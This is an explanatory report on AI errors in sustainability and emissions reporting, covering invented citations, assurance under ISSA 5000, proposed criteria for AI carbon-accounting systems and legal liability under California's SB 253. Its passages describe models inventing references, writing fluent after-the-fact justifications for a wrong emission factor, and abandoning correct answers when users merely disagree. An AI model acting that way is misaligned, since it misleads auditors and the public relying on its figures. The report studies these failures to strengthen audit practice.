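The McKinsey report that EY cited had appeared six months earlier, under the same title, in the source list of a post on a small British financial technology site. EY seems to have copied the reference from there, directly or through an AI tool. A Canberra Times article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers then cited EY's report, and GPTZero got Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity to repeat the report's false claims. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper reused claims from KPMG's report. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, Tian calls such repetitions "secondary hallucinations" and expects them to spread because both people and AI systems trust the big firms.

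Each time a figure with an invented citation is repeated, it becomes harder to catch. Suppose a consultancy's guide to low-carbon purchasing gives 0.7 kg of CO2e per kilogram for blast-furnace steel and cites a report that doesn't exist. A manufacturer uses the factor and cites the guide. Its reviewer finds 0.7 in the guide and approves the figure without reaching the invented report, which only the guide cites. If a trade magazine has also printed the number, the reviewer may take it for independent confirmation. A language model with web search could make the same mistake, because retrieval only ensures that the number appears in some source.

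If the guide were withdrawn, the number would stay in the manufacturer's spreadsheet with a dead link, which a later reviewer could take as a sign that the source was invented. The remedy is to trace a factor to whoever measured or calculated it, rather than stopping at the first respectable document that repeats it. Scientific papers are not a safe place to stop either. Raconteur cites a study in The Lancet that found that about 57 in every 10,000 biomedical papers now contain fabricated references, 12 times as many as in 2023.

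### Why no company's emissions report is among them

None of these cases is a confirmed AI error in a company's own emissions or sustainability report. That is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because the methods that exposed these cases seldom work for emissions figures. Outsiders can look up a book or ask UBS about its software, but they can't recalculate a Scope 3 total without the purchase records and emission factors behind it. Many disclosures give no reference for individual factors, so a citation checker has nothing to flag. GPTZero's scans covered consultancies' publications, so they provide little evidence about other documents.

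Even when a company finds the mistake itself, the public may not learn that AI caused it. Companies seldom disclose where they used AI, and Deloitte did so for its Australian report only in the revised version. A company that restates its emissions can cite "an error in last year's figure" without saying whether a person or AI made it. Restatements also usually come a year or more after the original report, so mistakes in reports published in 2026 may not surface until 2027.

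A lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that serious AI errors are rare in sustainability disclosures. If 100 published reports contained such an error and each had a 1% chance of public exposure, there would be a 37% chance that none would be exposed. These numbers are hypothetical, and the true count could also be close to zero. An auditor with access to the company's records has a much better chance of finding an error than the readers, journalists and software firms that exposed the consultancies.

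## Auditing an AI-made estimate under the assurance standard ISSA 5000

A company that wants an independent check on its emissions figures hires an auditor, who can see the purchase records and emission factors that outsiders can't. In November 2024 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards accountants in many countries follow, issued ISSA 5000, a single standard for assurance on all sustainability information. It applies to reports on periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though auditors may apply it earlier. It replaces ISAE 3410, the older standard for greenhouse gas statements, which the IAASB is withdrawing from the same date (IAASB, 2025). The general standard ISAE 3000 will also stop applying to sustainability reports, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025).

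For companies that report on a calendar year, the first report that falls under ISSA 5000 covers 2027 and comes out in 2028.

*ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the standard, doesn't mention AI in its requirements on evidence, controls and estimates. An auditor therefore has to apply the same rules to an emission factor from a chatbot as to one from a handbook.

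### How many companies obtain assurance

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accounting bodies examined the reports of 1,400 of the largest companies in 22 jurisdictions. Of the companies that reported sustainability information for 2024, 75% obtained assurance on at least some of it, up from 51% in 2019 (IFAC, *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting*, 2026). In the same study, 83% of engagements worldwide provided limited assurance (Morrison, *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve*, 2026). Among the 100 largest American companies, 88% obtained assurance, and 99% of the assurance reports were limited. The worldwide figures suggest that only about one in eight large companies had reasonable assurance on any of their sustainability information.

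Companies obtain assurance for their greenhouse gas figures more often than for any other sustainability information. *The State of Play* (2024), an earlier IFAC report on jurisdictions outside the G20, found that 97% of companies with assurance had it for their greenhouse gas metrics. IFAC's figures don't separate the three scopes, and the steel in the running example belongs to Scope 3. If the company hires an auditor for Scope 1 and 2 only, no outsider checks the factor of 0.7. ISSA 5000 allows such partial engagements, but the auditor must first decide whether this narrower coverage is appropriate, for instance whether it leaves out information that could affect readers' decisions.

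ISSA 5000 lets firms other than audit firms do the work if they follow ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as those accountants follow. Audit firms did 59% of sustainability assurance engagements worldwide but only 32% in the United States.

### What each level of assurance requires

Limited and reasonable assurance require different work, but in both the auditor assesses whether the report contains a material misstatement. Materiality is the same for both because it depends on what readers need, not on how hard the auditor looks.

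| Part of the work | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for risks | For each disclosure as a whole | For each way a disclosure could be wrong, such as accuracy or completeness |
| Understanding the company's systems | By asking staff | By asking staff and carrying out other checks |
| Evaluating controls | Only if the auditor plans to rely on them | Required for key controls |
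| A figure that changes unexpectedly | Ask management and consider the answer | Ask management and obtain evidence for the answer |
| Estimates | Evaluate the method and any changes to it | Also test the method, assumptions and data, or make an independent estimate, or use later events |
| Conclusion | Nothing has come to the auditor's attention that suggests a material misstatement | The information is correct in all material respects |

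The row on estimates matters most for an AI-made factor. In a limited engagement, the auditor must evaluate whether the company has followed the reporting rules, whether its method is appropriate and consistent, and whether any changes are justified, but this list doesn't include the data. In the steel example, the method (tonnes bought times an industry-average factor) is sound, and only one piece of data is wrong.

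In ISSA 5000, a misstatement is a difference between the reported figure and the figure that a proper application of the reporting rules would give, so the auditor doesn't have to establish what the steel mill actually emitted. If the rules allow sector averages where supplier data are unavailable, a spend-based estimate can be far from actual emissions without being a misstatement. Applying a recycled-steel factor to blast-furnace steel is a misstatement, because it fails the GHG Protocol's criterion that a factor match the technology. The guidance gives the similar example of a company with coal and oil plants that uses the carbon dioxide factor for nuclear energy.

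### What counts as evidence

Information becomes evidence only after the auditor has evaluated its relevance and reliability. ISSA 5000 lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, freedom from bias, and a credible source. The auditor decides which of them matter in each case.

Two provisions of the standard could allow an invented source to go undetected. Auditors may accept records and documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them. They may also do less work on information from a highly reputable outside source, such as a national environmental agency. They are therefore less likely to check a false emission factor if the model falsely attributes it to such an agency. But once an auditor suspects that a document isn't authentic, the standard requires further investigation, and the guidance suggests asking the supposed publisher directly.

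ISSA 5000 has separate rules for work by a "management's expert", an individual or organisation with specialist knowledge whose work the company uses. The auditor has to evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity and understand how the company used the work. A consultancy that calculates footprints would fit this definition, but a chatbot doesn't because it is neither an individual nor an organisation. The auditor would presumably treat the chatbot as part of the company's own information system, which leaves management responsible for its output.

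Under both limited and reasonable assurance, the auditor must understand how the company identifies the methods, assumptions and data sources behind its estimates. If the auditor asks where the emission factors came from, the sustainability team may answer only that ChatGPT supplied them.

### The steel figure in an engagement

Suppose the company's true emissions are 10,000 tonnes of CO2e. Because it applied an emission factor of 0.7 instead of 2.0 to its 500 tonnes of steel, it reports 350 tonnes of CO2e for the steel instead of 1,000, and 9,350 in total.

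The auditor first sets a materiality threshold. ISSA 5000 suggests applying a percentage to the reported figure or another benchmark but doesn't specify the percentage. Five per cent is a common convention, which gives 468 tonnes on the 9,350 tonnes the auditor can see and 500 tonnes on the true total. The missing 650 tonnes exceed both thresholds, so the misstatement is material by size alone.

The auditor then asks for the factor's source, and three answers are likely. The employee may have only a chat window or a bare number, which leaves the factor unsupported. The employee may give a reference that doesn't exist, which a search would probably reveal. Or the reference may be real, such as worldsteel's average of 0.71 for steel made mostly from scrap. The third case is the hardest because 0.7 matches its source.

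Next, the auditor tries to reproduce the number. Asking the model again shows little, since it could repeat the same mistake. Recalculating 500 × 0.7 gives the reported 350 tonnes but confirms only the arithmetic. The useful check is one of ISSA 5000's sample procedures, in which the auditor compares emission factors with appropriate sources, such as government publications, and considers whether they apply in the circumstances.

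The auditor catches the error in the second half of that procedure, by checking whether the factor applies. Looking only for a match would miss it, because a published table has a factor close to 0.7. To check whether the factor applies, the auditor needs to know how the mill makes its steel. The invoice may not show this, but a letter or product certificate from the mill would.

If the mill uses a blast furnace, the auditor can calculate how far the reported 350 tonnes is from a supported estimate. The running example's factor of 2.0 gives 1,000 tonnes, and worldsteel's factor including mining, 2.66, gives 1,330. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor may use such a range to judge the company's estimate, provided that evidence supports every value in it. The reported figure is 650 tonnes below the bottom of the range and 980 below the top, so the auditor can conclude that it is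 materially wrong without knowing which factor is best.

A correct factor without a source would be a smaller problem. If the employee had copied 2.0 from a chatbot, the auditor could still find that the 1,000 tonnes lie within the range and accept the figure, despite the company's poor record-keeping.

The auditor must report a misstatement to management and request a correction. If management refuses and the error is material, the auditor can't give a clean conclusion. The auditor must also consider whether the error is a sign of others. A typing mistake may be isolated, but if an employee got one emission factor from a chatbot, the rest of the list may have come from there too. If the auditor can't obtain enough evidence either way, the standard requires the auditor to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the engagement.

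### How limited assurance could miss it

All of this assumes that the auditor tests the steel entry. Auditors test only a selection of entries, and they may select fewer in a limited engagement than in a reasonable one. Suppose the company's inventory has 200 entries, and the auditor tests 25 in a limited engagement and 60 in a reasonable one. These numbers are illustrative, since ISSA 5000 prescribes no sample sizes. The table shows the chance that the steel entry is among those tested.

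| How the auditor selects entries | 25 selections | 60 selections |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.5% | 30% |
| In proportion to reported tonnes | 61% | 90% |
| In proportion to true tonnes, if the auditor knew them | 93% | 99.8% |

Selecting entries in proportion to their tonnes directs testing to those that can contain large errors, but it works badly for understatements. The mistake shrank the steel entry from 10% of the inventory to under 4%, which also made it less likely to be tested. An auditor who examines only the large entries could skip it. ISSA 5000 requires a working threshold below the materiality threshold, so that small errors don't add up to a large one. Auditors often set it at about three quarters of the materiality threshold, which here would be 351 tonnes, just above the steel entry's 350.

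The auditor could also catch the mistake by comparing the estimate with the previous year's figure. If the company reported 1,000 tonnes for the same steel last year, a fall of 65% should stand out. In a limited engagement, however, the auditor may look only at broad trends, and the total has fallen from 10,000 tonnes to 9,350, about what a company with a reduction target would hope to report. Even if the auditor notices the steel figure, management may explain that the mill now uses more scrap. In a limited engagement the auditor has to consider this explanation and decide whether to do more, while in a reasonable engagement the auditor has to obtain evidence for it, and a request to the mill would expose the mistake.

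As a safeguard in limited assurance, an auditor who has reason to believe that the report may be materially misstated must do more work until they have either dismissed or confirmed the suspicion. The difficulty is finding a reason for suspicion in the first place. In the steel example, the auditor's best chance is probably to ask directly where the factors came from, which takes almost no effort.

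The record of assurance without AI gives some reason to keep expectations of it modest. Cohen, Rouen and Sachdeva studied the emissions figures that American companies later revised and found that assurance didn't explain which figures changed.

### What a language model makes harder

Auditors can rely on ordinary software to do the same thing every time. ISSA 5000 refers to "the inherent consistency of IT processing" and allows an auditor to rely heavily on evidence that the company has installed an automated control and prevents unnoticed changes to the program. If a control hasn't changed, the auditor may test it as rarely as every third engagement.

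Language models fit these rules poorly. A model normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question may produce 0.7 one day and 1.9 the next. Settings that reduce the randomness don't always eliminate it. Small changes to the question can also change the answer. Angelico and Bernardini found that ChatGPT's emissions figures for banks changed with the number of banks in the request. A test of 25 answers is therefore weaker evidence about the next 1,000 than a test of 25 calculations by a spreadsheet formula.

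Asking the model the same question repeatedly can reveal that a company recorded a stray answer. If the company's figure is 0.7, and the model gives 0.7 once in 20 attempts and about 2.0 in the others, the figure is evidently an outlier. But 20 identical answers show only that the model is consistent, because a model that confuses blast-furnace steel with recycled steel could repeat its mistake every time.

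The model may also be unavailable by the time the auditor asks about it. American companies published their assured sustainability information on average 124 days after their financial audit reports, according to Morrison. Restatements can follow years later. Developers retire old models, and a public chatbot can switch to a new one without the user noticing. An auditor can normally inspect the log of changes to a company's own software, but for a chatbot that log, if there is one, belongs to the developer. A new version's answer of 2.0 would not show where last year's 0.7 came from.

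If the auditor asks why the factor is 0.7, the employee may pass the question to the model, which can easily write that the value reflects the typical share of recycled material in commercial steel. Nobody used this explanation to choose the factor, because the model wrote it afterward. The auditor should give it no more weight than any other unsupported statement, and should ask for records from the day the company chose the number.

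### Fraud, targets and promises

ISSA 5000 defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. A hallucinated factor isn't fraud in itself, because nobody intended it. But an employee who discovers that a reference is invented and leaves it in the report may be committing fraud, because that choice is deliberate.

Random output also creates a new way to cheat, since an employee could ask for the steel factor ten times and keep the lowest answer. Each answer might look defensible, but the choice would be biased. ISSA 5000 requires the auditor to consider whether management's judgements show bias even if each is reasonable, and it treats bias intended to mislead as fraud. In a reasonable engagement, the auditor must also assume a high risk that managers could override the company's controls, and must test the adjustments made while assembling the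 report. According to the guidance, auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely to miss fraud in a limited engagement than in a reasonable one.

Statements about the future are harder to assure than figures about the past. For a target, the auditor looks for evidence of whether it exists, whether management intends to pursue it, and whether it has a reasonable basis, but doesn't have to find out whether the company will meet it. AB magazine's *Get ready for ISSA 5000* describes a case study in which an auditor assures a fictional company's net-zero target in this way. The assurance covers how the company prepared and explained the target, but the outcome remains uncertain.

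In the earlier example of a company that plans to replace some of its diesel vans by 2028, the auditor could look for board minutes or a budget. ISSA 5000 also recognises that a passage's tone or focus on good news can mislead readers.

Much of this text may lie outside the engagement, because many auditors assure only selected figures. ISSA 5000 still requires the auditor to read the rest of the document and consider whether it conflicts with the assured information. If the company's Scope 1 figure shows no drop in van emissions, a claim that it has already replaced the vans should look inconsistent to the auditor.

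### Guidance on AI since 2025

Guidance from regulators and standard setters deals mostly with auditors' own use of AI. In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, published guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits, which its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first from any audit regulator. According to GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*, the risks it covers include auditors misusing a tool's output, deficient output, and work that doesn't meet auditing standards. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the remedies into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. How much of each a firm needs is a matter of professional judgement.

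These risks also apply to emissions work. If the auditor checks the steel emission factor by asking a model similar to the company's, both models may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A separate model that can't see the first one's reasoning is a better check, as Watershed's test showed. ISSA 5000 warns auditors about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without testing it. It also requires enough documentation for an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement to understand what the team did and found, so a note saying "checked with AI" isn't enough.

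For now, an auditor who receives an AI-made emissions figure has to work from the general rules. The IAASB is preparing non-binding guidance after holding eight roundtables on AI in audit and assurance in the second half of 2025, with more than 240 participants (IAASB, *Technology Quality Management Roundtables*, 2026). The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* would also change three of its standards for financial audits, including a new definition of audit evidence for "today's digital environment". The IAASB (2026) plans to finish these changes in the last quarter of 2027, but they won't directly alter ISSA 5000 because they concern financial statements.

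### Whether a logged model leaves a better record than a spreadsheet

A company could reply that its existing records are no better. Many emissions inventories are spreadsheets of emission factors entered, perhaps without a source, by someone who has since changed jobs. People's choices of factors aren't reproducible either, as a beginner found when matching them by hand for Amazon's researchers.

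A well-designed AI system can record much more. For the steel, it could keep the invoice line, the exact prompt, the model's version, the database rows it retrieved, the row it chose, the time, and the name of the person who approved it. An auditor could then see that the model retrieved ten steel factors and chose the one for recycled metal. The quotations that *Scope3Trace* stores with each figure serve the same purpose. The auditor could judge the choice from the recorded row and the invoice, without rerunning the model.

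A complete log would also show whether an employee asked the model ten times and kept the lowest estimate, which a spreadsheet with a single typed value could not. For this to work, the log must include the discarded estimates, and the company must not be able to edit it afterwards.

If the company adds an ordinary program that rejects any factor missing from an approved database, the auditor can test that program in the traditional way, because it gives the same result every time. Someone still has to check the large purchases, since the program would accept the recycled-steel row. One proposal goes further and would have auditors test the whole AI system instead of individual figures.

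The reply therefore holds for companies that use such systems, but not for the many teams that rely on public chatbots. To an auditor, a saved conversation is about as useful as the unexplained number in the old spreadsheet, and worse if it contains a false reference.

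## A proposal to validate the AI system instead of each figure

In September 2025, six researchers at the carbon accounting company Watershed proposed a way to audit AI systems that produce more emission factors than anyone can check. In *Criteria for Credible AI-assisted Carbon Footprinting Systems*, Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues (2025) argue that reviewers should test the system as a whole (system-level evaluation) instead of checking every figure (line-item review). Reviewers would judge a system by its benchmark scores, its indications of data quality and uncertainty, and its documentation.

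The researchers consulted two environmental verification firms, one in Europe and one in North America, and more than a dozen practitioners at large companies. They then tested draft criteria on Watershed's own systems. The paper gives no test scores. The scores for Watershed's system in earlier sections come from papers the company published in 2026.

### The criteria

The criteria cover two uses of AI. In mapping, the system matches each purchase to an existing emission factor, as Amazon's Parakeet does. In modelling, it builds a product's whole footprint, including unlisted materials and energy.

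| | Mapping (12 criteria) | Modelling (9 more) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Agreement with experts' choices, stable results across industries and input formats, sensible substitutes where no exact factor exists, repeatable answers, warnings about poor matches | Tests of both parts and totals, improvement as data accumulate, indications of uncertainty |
| Documentation | Method, data sources, versions, decision rules, audit trail, use of feedback, place in the GHG Protocol's ranking of methods | Data sources, AI methods, calculation, limitations, main assumptions, largest sources of emissions |

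Only four of the 21 criteria apply to each individual result, including the warnings about poor matches. The provider demonstrates that the system as a whole meets the other 17 and updates the demonstration after every major change. The researchers wrote no criteria for footprints that have to comply with a formal standard, because each standard has its own rules.

To measure repeatability, they suggest running the same item several times and calculating

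*repeatability score = runs that give the most common answer ÷ all runs*

If a system maps the same steel purchase ten times and assigns the blast-furnace factor eight times and the recycled one twice, it scores 0.8. A system that assigns the recycled factor all ten times scores 1 even if that factor is wrong, so the measure is useful only alongside a test of accuracy.

Ulissi and colleagues do not set pass marks, because few benchmarks with reliable answers exist. They expect nearly 100% agreement with experts where an exact factor exists and accept less for complex plastics and chemicals. They would also tolerate a weaker system if a company used it only for small parts.

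They argue for evaluating the system as a whole because companies buy too many things for experts to check every match, and experts often disagree about the right match anyway. If tests show how large a system's errors are, they say, the company can report those errors as uncertainty. They conclude that companies can rely on a system that has passed such tests, and that reviewers need to check only its most important results.

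### Too many purchases to check

Ulissi and colleagues estimate that an expert needs at least ten minutes to match one material to a detailed database, and that large companies often buy more than 10,000 different materials. At that rate, matching 10,000 materials would take one person about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work.

That is a strong argument against checking everything, but auditors already check only a selection, so it is better to compare two ways of using a limited number of hours. If an expert spends 50 hours checking 300 randomly chosen matches and finds 15 wrong, the system's error rate on this company's purchases is probably between 3% and 8%, whether the company has 10,000 materials or 100,000.

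An error rate measures how often materials are matched incorrectly, not how much those errors change total emissions, so the expert should also check the largest purchases. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 materials account for 8,000 of a company's 10,000 tonnes of emissions. Checking them takes about 33 hours. The emissions calculated for the other 9,800 would then have to be off by a combined 25% to change the total by 500 tonnes, or 5%. Ulissi and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors keep reviewing the most critical results, so their proposal is closer to an ordinary audit than the contrast with line-item review suggests.

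The auditor still has to choose the 200 carefully, because an understated purchase such as the steel could drop off a list ranked by reported emissions. Ranking purchases by their emissions at the highest factor for each material type would prevent this. The steel would then count as 1,330 tonnes instead of 350 and stay near the top.

### Experts who disagree

Watershed's experts sometimes took substantially different approaches to the same materials. Donaldson and colleagues add that life cycle assessment has no widely accepted way to score expert agreement or settle disputes. A line-item review may therefore replace the system's judgement with one expert's opinion.

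But the same disagreement weakens the benchmarks, because experts also write the answer keys. If a system disagrees with the key on 10% of items, some of its answers there may be as good as the key's. One remedy is to accept several answers per item, as Watershed did in its later tests. Another is to check whether the system agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. If two experts agree on 85% of items and the system agrees with each of them on 85%, the test gives no reason to trust the system less than a third expert.

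Experts also disagree more about some figures than others. Two competent analysts could choose different factors for blast-furnace steel, but neither would defend 0.7. A benchmark should count answers like that separately, since expert disagreement doesn't excuse them.

### Errors reported as uncertainty

This is the weakest step, because a range doesn't describe a wrong match. A range such as "1,000 tonnes, plus or minus 20%" makes sense if the company has the right emission factor for its steel but the mill may differ somewhat from the average. If a system is right about 95 purchases and off threefold on the other five, no single range fits both groups. Such an error would presumably still be a misstatement under ISSA 5000 even if the company printed a wider range.

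The criteria also don't require stating the size of the errors in tonnes. Ulissi and colleagues considered requiring numerical uncertainty but dropped the idea because the best methods without AI don't achieve it either. For mapping, they think a qualitative rating of each match would probably be enough. A reviewer can use such ratings to decide which matches to check, but not to estimate how far off the total could be.

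Even when the size of the errors is known, it matters whether they are random or systematic. Random errors partly cancel in a total because some are too high and others too low, while systematic errors add up because they are in the same direction. Suppose a company makes 1,000 purchases that each cause 10 tonnes of emissions, and compares two AI systems for estimating those emissions.

| | Error on each purchase | Typical error in the 10,000-tonne total |
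|---|---|---|
| System A | 30% too high or too low, at random | 95 tonnes (1%) |
| System B | 5% too low every time | 500 tonnes (5%) |

On a benchmark that scores individual purchases, System B would be six times as accurate as System A, but the error in its total is about five times as large. The gap widens as the number of purchases grows, because the percentage error in System A's total keeps shrinking while System B's stays at 5%. Cancellation also requires that no single purchase dominate the total. If one purchase caused 4,000 of the 10,000 tonnes, a 30% error on it would be 1,200 tonnes.

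Systematic errors are likely. Emission factors from a model of the American economy understate the emissions of most Chinese goods, and a language model may consistently choose the factor for recycled material when an invoice doesn't specify the production process. None of the 21 criteria requires a provider to report whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low.

Watershed could reply that its later test of whole footprints found estimates too high about as often as too low. That is reassuring for a company whose purchases resemble the test products, but the errors may not cancel for a company that buys a different mix. If a system's estimates are 20% too low for metals and 20% too high for plastics, the errors cancel in a benchmark with equal emissions from each. For a company with 8,000 tonnes from metals and 2,000 from plastics, the same errors make the total 1,200 tonnes too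 low.

A systematic error is easier to correct than a random one once someone has measured it. If estimates for metals are consistently 20% too low, the company can divide them by 0.8. Providers would need to publish the average error for each type of material and say whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Reliance on a tested system

A system may do worse on a company's own purchases than on the benchmark, as Watershed's did when Watershed tested it on customers' vaguer records. To address this, Ulissi and colleagues want results broken down by industry, and a warning when a company uses it on materials outside the system's area of competence. They also suggest further tests based on real company data, with abbreviations, misspellings and different languages. A random sample from the company's own ledger, like the 300 matches above, would address the problem more directly.

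Providers also change their systems after testing them. The criteria require version records and a new evaluation after each major update, but they don't define "major". They also reward systems that improve over time, though these improvements make it harder to compare figures between years. If a new version corrects the steel factor from 0.7 to 2.0, the company will report an increase of 650 tonnes that didn't happen, unless it recalculates the earlier year.

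Retesting is cheap, however. Parakeet cost one cent per match, so at that rate running 300 items again would cost about $3, and the experts have to write the answer key only once. A provider could therefore retest after every change, including changes to the underlying language model, and nobody would have to decide which changes are major.

Ulissi and colleagues found in their pilots that testing whole footprints was not enough, because a system could reach the right result for the wrong reasons. PCFBench later showed that general-purpose models can produce a correct total from wrong parts. Ulissi and colleagues ask for tests of the parts too, but only "where feasible". They suggest, for example, comparing a model's energy figures with the theoretical minimum for the process. Heating and melting a kilogram of aluminium takes at least about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, so a footprint that lists 0.1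 must be wrong. This check catches impossible figures but not wrong ones that are physically possible.

How well a test predicts untested results depends on which part of the system it covers. Ulissi and colleagues propose that auditors who have checked the software for unit conversions needn't check every conversion, which is reasonable because ordinary code does the same thing each time. They apply the same reasoning to assumptions, and would let reviewers skip some if the system can justify the key ones. The argument is much weaker there, because a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong emission factor.

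The proposal also allows the audit trail to cover a set of examples instead of every product, because language models don't always give the same answer. But an auditor who selects a steel purchase to check needs the record for that purchase, and storing it costs little.

All six researchers worked for Watershed, which sells such a system and would benefit if its customers needed fewer outside reviews. They tested the criteria on their own products and dropped requirements they judged unfeasible. The criteria have no pass marks, so a seller could claim to meet them with a mediocre score. However, the researchers published the criteria for anyone to criticise, and the arithmetic about 10,000 materials doesn't depend on who does it. They also warn that companies could spend millions of dollars on repetitive reviews, money they could use to cut emissions. That is plausible, but a seller would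 be expected to say it, so the tests would be more convincing if someone else ran them.

### Testing by outsiders

Ulissi and colleagues point to the Partnership for Carbon Transparency as a possible template. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development runs it to help suppliers exchange product footprints, and its framework includes the idea of third-party assurance for the system that generates the footprints. Ulissi and colleagues also call for open datasets and public leaderboards, with the test answers kept out of models' training data. Watershed's own PCFBench, which competitors can run, is a step towards this.

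A United Nations project sounds like the missing independent test. On 13 November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change launched its Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity. Brazil, the UN and UNESCO co-chair the initiative. They founded it in November 2024 to strengthen research and measures against climate disinformation, according to the United Nations' *Brazil, UN and UNESCO launch Global Initiative for Information Integrity* (2024).

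The Priorities are recommendations, although the headline of Sustainability Online's *New initiative to assess integrity of AI for climate information launched* (2026) suggests a testing programme. They recommend that AI companies assess how their own systems affect the integrity of climate information and publish the findings, according to Global Issues' *COP31* (2026). They also recommend that the companies disclose their energy use and their carbon, water and land footprints. The launch announcements describe no common benchmark, no outside tester and no check of the emission factors or company footprints that AI systems produce.

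Germany has committed €2 million to a UNESCO-administered fund for research, communication strategies and public awareness campaigns, according to IANS's *COP31* (2026). Nobody has announced a grant for testing emissions estimates.

UNESCO and University College London did present a test at the conference three days later, covering up to 33 models in 13 languages. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) summarises the results. The best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly, but even the strongest scored only 71–77% when judging whether a piece of evidence supported a scientific claim. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili. This gap matters for a company with suppliers in East Africa, although the questions covered climate science and policy rather than invoices.

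The researchers also challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came after simple disagreement alone.

Nobody seems to have run this test on emission factors, but a sustainability manager could easily apply the same pressure by objecting that 2.0 seems high for steel. A benchmark that asks each question once would miss a model that changes its answer to 0.7 after that objection. The Watershed criteria test whether answers stay stable when a product's description changes slightly, but not when a user objects. A provider could add this test by challenging each correct match once and counting how many change.

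## Legal liability for a false emissions figure or green claim

Whether a company has to pay for publishing a false emissions figure depends on the law. California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act (SB 253) is the most useful example because it has a specific rule for misstatements in Scope 3 figures. The rule is lenient, and in November 2026 a federal appeals court found that California probably can't require Scope 3 figures at all.

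### What SB 253 requires

SB 253 applies to companies formed in the United States that do business in California and had more than $1 billion in revenue in the previous fiscal year. It covers their worldwide emissions. The appeals court estimated that about 1,971 companies fall under it, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

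The statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 38532* requires companies to follow the GHG Protocol's standards and allows them to use industry averages and other generic data for Scope 3 emissions. A spend-based estimate can therefore comply with the law.

The first reports were due on 10 November 2026 and covered only Scope 1 and 2. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the programme, had moved the deadline from 10 August. Its regulation took effect on 12 October, less than a month before the new deadline, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). In the first year, companies that already had emissions data by 5 December 2024, or were collecting them, could submit an existing report. The others could send a letter explaining that they had no data.

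| | Scope 1 and 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 2026 | 2027 (a court has blocked this for now) |
| Limited assurance | From 2026 | From 2030 |
| Reasonable assurance | From 2030 | No date |
| Largest penalty | $500,000 a year for all violations together | Part of the same $500,000 |

CARB told companies it wouldn't require assurance for the 2026 reports, so the first figures may have had no outside check. The state must publish each report within 90 days of receiving it, which means by 8 February 2027 for reports that arrived on the deadline.

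### Why the court blocked Scope 3 reporting

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing that SB 253 and a companion law on climate risks violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on 9 November 2026, the day before the first reports were due.

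The Ninth Circuit majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. California therefore had to meet only a moderate legal test, and the court let this part of SB 253 proceed. Scope 3 figures concern what other companies do, so the majority applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that its rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026).

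The Scope 3 requirement failed partly because the figures are inaccurate. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court reasoned that companies would have to collect data from suppliers or rely on averages, and held that neither was accurate enough to justify the requirement when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. The state's estimates would presumably rest on the same averages, but they would burden companies less. Better estimation tools, with or without AI, might not make the requirement lawful, because the court also found the link between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions too weak.

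California had also argued that it needed the law to prevent misleading speech by companies that advertise their climate commitments. The court found too little evidence that companies discussing climate change routinely mislead.

The ruling is preliminary, and further appeals are possible. The district court still has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. The statute has a clause meant to preserve the remaining provisions if a court strikes one down, but if the judge decides they can't be separated, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be struck down too.

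### Mistakes made in good faith

If the Scope 3 requirement survives, SB 253 protects companies from penalties for misstatements in Scope 3 disclosures "made with a reasonable basis and disclosed in good faith". Another clause limits Scope 3 penalties between 2027 and 2030 to companies that fail to file. During those years a company could publish an invented Scope 3 figure without risking a penalty under the statute, even if it knew the figure was false.

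Suppose three companies each buy the 500 tonnes of blast-furnace steel from the running example and report 350 tonnes of CO2e instead of 1,000. Assume the Scope 3 requirement is in force and the penalty-free years are over.

The first company used a matching tool that it had tested on 300 purchases from its own ledger. It had also checked the largest items by hand and kept a log of every match. The invoice didn't mention how the steel was made, and the tool chose the emission factor for recycled steel. This company probably has the protection, because it can show why it trusted the tool, and nobody knew about the error. Its case would be weaker if the tool had marked the match as poor and nobody had checked it.

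At the second company, an employee pasted a factor of 0.7 from a chatbot without checking it. The employee may have sincerely believed the number, which would satisfy good faith, but it is hard to see a reasonable basis for using a factor without a source when a published table was easy to find. The company could correctly reply that 0.7 is a plausible value for steel in general, but a company that buys so much steel could have asked the mill how the steel was made.

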